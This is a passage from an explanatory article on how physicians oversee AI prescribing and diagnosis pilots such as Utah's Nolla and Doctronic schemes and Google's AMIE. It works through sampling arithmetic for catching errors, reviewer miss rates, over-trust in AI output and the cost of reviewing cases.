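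*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. Nolla's goes further than Doctronic's because its AI issues new prescriptions, for acne. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

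Only the first 100 patients get a human check before they can act on the AI's decision. Later reviews can protect future patients by exposing a fault, but the patient under review may already be using the wrong treatment by the time a physician spots the mistake.

### What a weekly sample can detect

The chance that a random sample contains at least one error depends on how common errors are and how many prescriptions the physicians check. If 1 prescription in 100 is wrong, each one has a 99% chance of being right. The chance that 20 in a row are all right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 82%. The chance of finding at least one error is the remaining 18%. In general, it is

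1 − (1 − error rate)^(number checked)

| Prescriptions checked | If 1 in 20 is wrong | If 1 in 100 is wrong | If 1 in 1,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | nearly 100% | 99% | 39% |

Physicians who review Nolla's first 500 prescriptions will almost certainly see an error that affects 1 in 100 patients, but more likely than not they won't see one that affects 1 in 1,000. The company would then move on to weekly samples with the fault still in place.

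Suppose the AI then issues 1,000 prescriptions a week and physicians check 20 of them. An error that affects 1 in 1,000 patients would happen about once a week, but the physicians would find one about once every 50 weeks. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they would have to check nearly 3,000 prescriptions, which would take almost three years.

Small samples are much better at catching a sudden, large fault. If a software update made 1 prescription in 20 wrong, physicians checking 20 a week would have a 64% chance of noticing in the first week and an 87% chance within two. A weekly sample may therefore be reasonable for acne creams, where a rare mistake is unlikely to do lasting damage, but it would be a poor safeguard for a blood thinner, where one mistake could kill someone.

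Physicians can find more errors with the same effort if they know where errors are most likely. Suppose 1 prescription in 100 is wrong, and half of the errors affect the 10% of patients who take several other drugs. The error rate in that group is 5%, so a sample of 20 prescriptions from it has a 64% chance of including an error, compared with 18% for 20 drawn from all patients. The company would still need some random checks to find errors nobody expected.

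### What reviewers miss

The table assumes that a physician recognises every error in the sample. If physicians recognise only 70% of them, the chance of catching a 1-in-100 error in a sample of 20 falls from 18% to 13%. Reviewers can miss errors because they don't read the material, they trust the machine, or the error isn't visible in what they read.

In Boston, the clinic doctors reported in 16 of 60 surveys that they had no chance to look at AMIE's transcript or summary before the visit. This was partly because of a delay in sending them, which a system built into the clinic's records could reduce. But a safety plan that relies on busy doctors reading a document still has to cover the visits when they don't read it.

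The evidence on trust is more limited. The physicians who supervised AMIE warned that doctors might rely on it too much or stop considering diagnoses it hadn't suggested. In 57% of the visits for which doctors had read the transcript, they thought the chat had probably or definitely changed what they did. The study didn't separate cases where AMIE was right from cases where it was wrong, so it is unclear how often this influence helped. In Utah, agreement may have risen from 91% to 97% because the second review corrected hasty objections by the first physician. If the second reviewers knew what the AI had recommended, some of them may also have deferred to it.

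The heart-gene cases are more direct evidence that professionals can trust a machine's output too much, although the output came from a genetic test, not an AI assistant. A pilot could measure the problem by adding known errors to the cases that physicians review and counting how many they catch. Agreement rates can't measure it, because a physician who approves everything without reading it would agree with the AI 100% of the time.

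Giving physicians the AI's reasoning may not help much. Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE's confidence grew during a conversation whether or not it was approaching the right diagnosis. A reviewer who read its reasoning could see its confidence rising but couldn't tell whether that confidence was justified.

Even a careful reviewer can't see what the patient left out. At a meeting of Utah's medical board, a Dr Smith said that an AI can only be as good as the information it has, and that patients may omit part of their history, according to minutes published by the state. If a patient doesn't mention a new drug, both the AI and a physician who reads the same answers may approve a dangerous renewal. Access to the medical record would help, and the state's listed changes to the pilot include stronger requirements for it.

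### The cost of reviewing everyone

Live supervision, as used in Boston, takes a physician at least as long as the chat itself, and Brodeur and colleagues call it resource-intensive. It made sense for a first study with real patients, but a clinic that hoped to save its doctors' time could not keep it up.

Reviewing a renewal takes less time, but serious errors may be rare. If a review takes two minutes and 1 renewal in 1,000 contains a serious error, physicians would spend about 33 hours per error caught if they caught them all, or 48 hours if they missed three in ten. If 1 renewal in 100 contained a serious error and they caught them all, they would spend a little over three hours per error. Spending 33 hours would be worthwhile to prevent a death, but not to replace an acne cream with a slightly better one.

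Reviewing only the cases that need it would be cheaper. BRCA-DIRECT did this by having counsellors speak to the few women whom a reliable laboratory test had identified as having harmful variants. Doctronic's AI also refers some cases to a physician, but it has to identify them itself. An overconfident model would refer too few, and a wrong recommendation to renew a drug is hard to distinguish from a right one.

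Google Research's *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* describes another arrangement Google has tested, in which the AI interviews the patient but gives no advice. A physician later reads and edits the AI's notes, then either approves a message to the patient or asks for another consultation. The physician checks the AI's work before the patient acts on it, but doesn't have to watch the chat. In simulated consultations, the AI's notes and proposed plans were better than those of doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants working under the same rules. However, the patients were actors, so the test can't show how many errors this kind of review would miss in a real clinic.
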